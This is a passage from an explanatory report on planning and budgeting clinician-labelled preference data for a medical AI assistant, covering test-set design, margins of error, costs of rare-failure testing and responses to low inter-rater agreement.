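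These checks use 400 separate labels so that the final test stays untouched. Lambert describes contracts with a similar schedule, in which batches arrive weekly over about six weeks. Teams discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, and hope the data will improve their model by the fourth or fifth week. A team that spent its whole budget in the first week would have no money left to correct its instructions.

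Twenty clinicians who did not contribute to the training data label the final test. Each labels 30 ordinary pairs that no one else sees and 30 severe-risk pairs that three other clinicians also label, for a total of 600 ordinary pairs and 150 severe-risk pairs. The severe-risk pairs get more labels each because they are harder to find.

On the ordinary pairs, the margin of error depends partly on how much the preference model's accuracy varies from one clinician's labels to another's. If it varies as much as leniency did in HealthBench (a standard deviation of 6.6 points), a model with 80% accuracy would have a margin of about 4 points. The team can stop recruiting once the margin calculated from the actual spread across clinicians is 5 points or less. It should calculate the margin without looking at which version of the model is ahead, since stopping at a favourable moment would bias the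 comparison.

The budget can't cover a strong guarantee against rare failures. Even if the model ranked all 150 severe pairs correctly, its true error rate on such pairs could still be 2%. Showing that the finished assistant fails in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations would take 4,300 ratings. These would cost about $36,000 at the same speed, or $14,000 if raters could answer a narrow yes-or-no question in two minutes. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the conversations. The team should pay for this test separately and repeat it whenever the assistant changes substantially.

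### If the pilot finds low agreement

Suppose the pilot gives a kappa of 0.3, which in a balanced comparison means that two clinicians agree on 65% of pairs. Pairs shown twice to the same clinician help to explain the disagreement. If clinicians reverse their own choices about as often as they contradict each other, the question is probably unclear or the replies are too similar. If they repeat their own choices 90% of the time, slips are too rare to explain the disagreement, so they must be applying different standards.

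The two explanations call for different budgets:

| Labels, or equivalent time | Kappa of 0.5 or more | Low kappa, unclear question | Low kappa, different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sessions | 540 | 720 | 900 |
| Pilots | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Survey of the profession | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Final test | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Check on progress | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Training data | 3,260 | 2,480 | 1,508 |

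If the question is unclear, the team rewrites it and pays for the second pilot. The training set shrinks by a quarter, but if kappa rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the remaining labels are worth about 1,240 clean ones instead of 980. If the second pilot is no better, a third would need an even larger improvement to justify its cost, and the team should consider a different task, such as a checklist of specific faults.

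If the ten raters apply different standards, collecting more labels from them will not help. The team instead surveys 96 clinicians on ten disputed points to learn how common each view is. At a minute per answer, the survey takes 16 hours of clinicians' time in total and costs $1,600. Someone then has to choose which standard the assistant will follow.

The final test also needs more clinicians. If the model's accuracy varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the ordinary pairs is about 7 points with twenty clinicians and about 5 with forty clinicians who have the same workload. The team should report results separately for clinicians who hold different views, since an average of 75% could combine 90% for one group and 60% for the other.

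Less than half of the original training data remains. At the rates measured on small datasets, halving the number of labels lowers accuracy by 3 or 4 points. That loss may be acceptable if the labels follow a standard that the team has deliberately chosen. Otherwise, the team could have the clinicians write that standard down as rules and use some of the 1,508 labels to check an AI grader. OpenAI's researchers used 518 labelled conversations for this kind of check.
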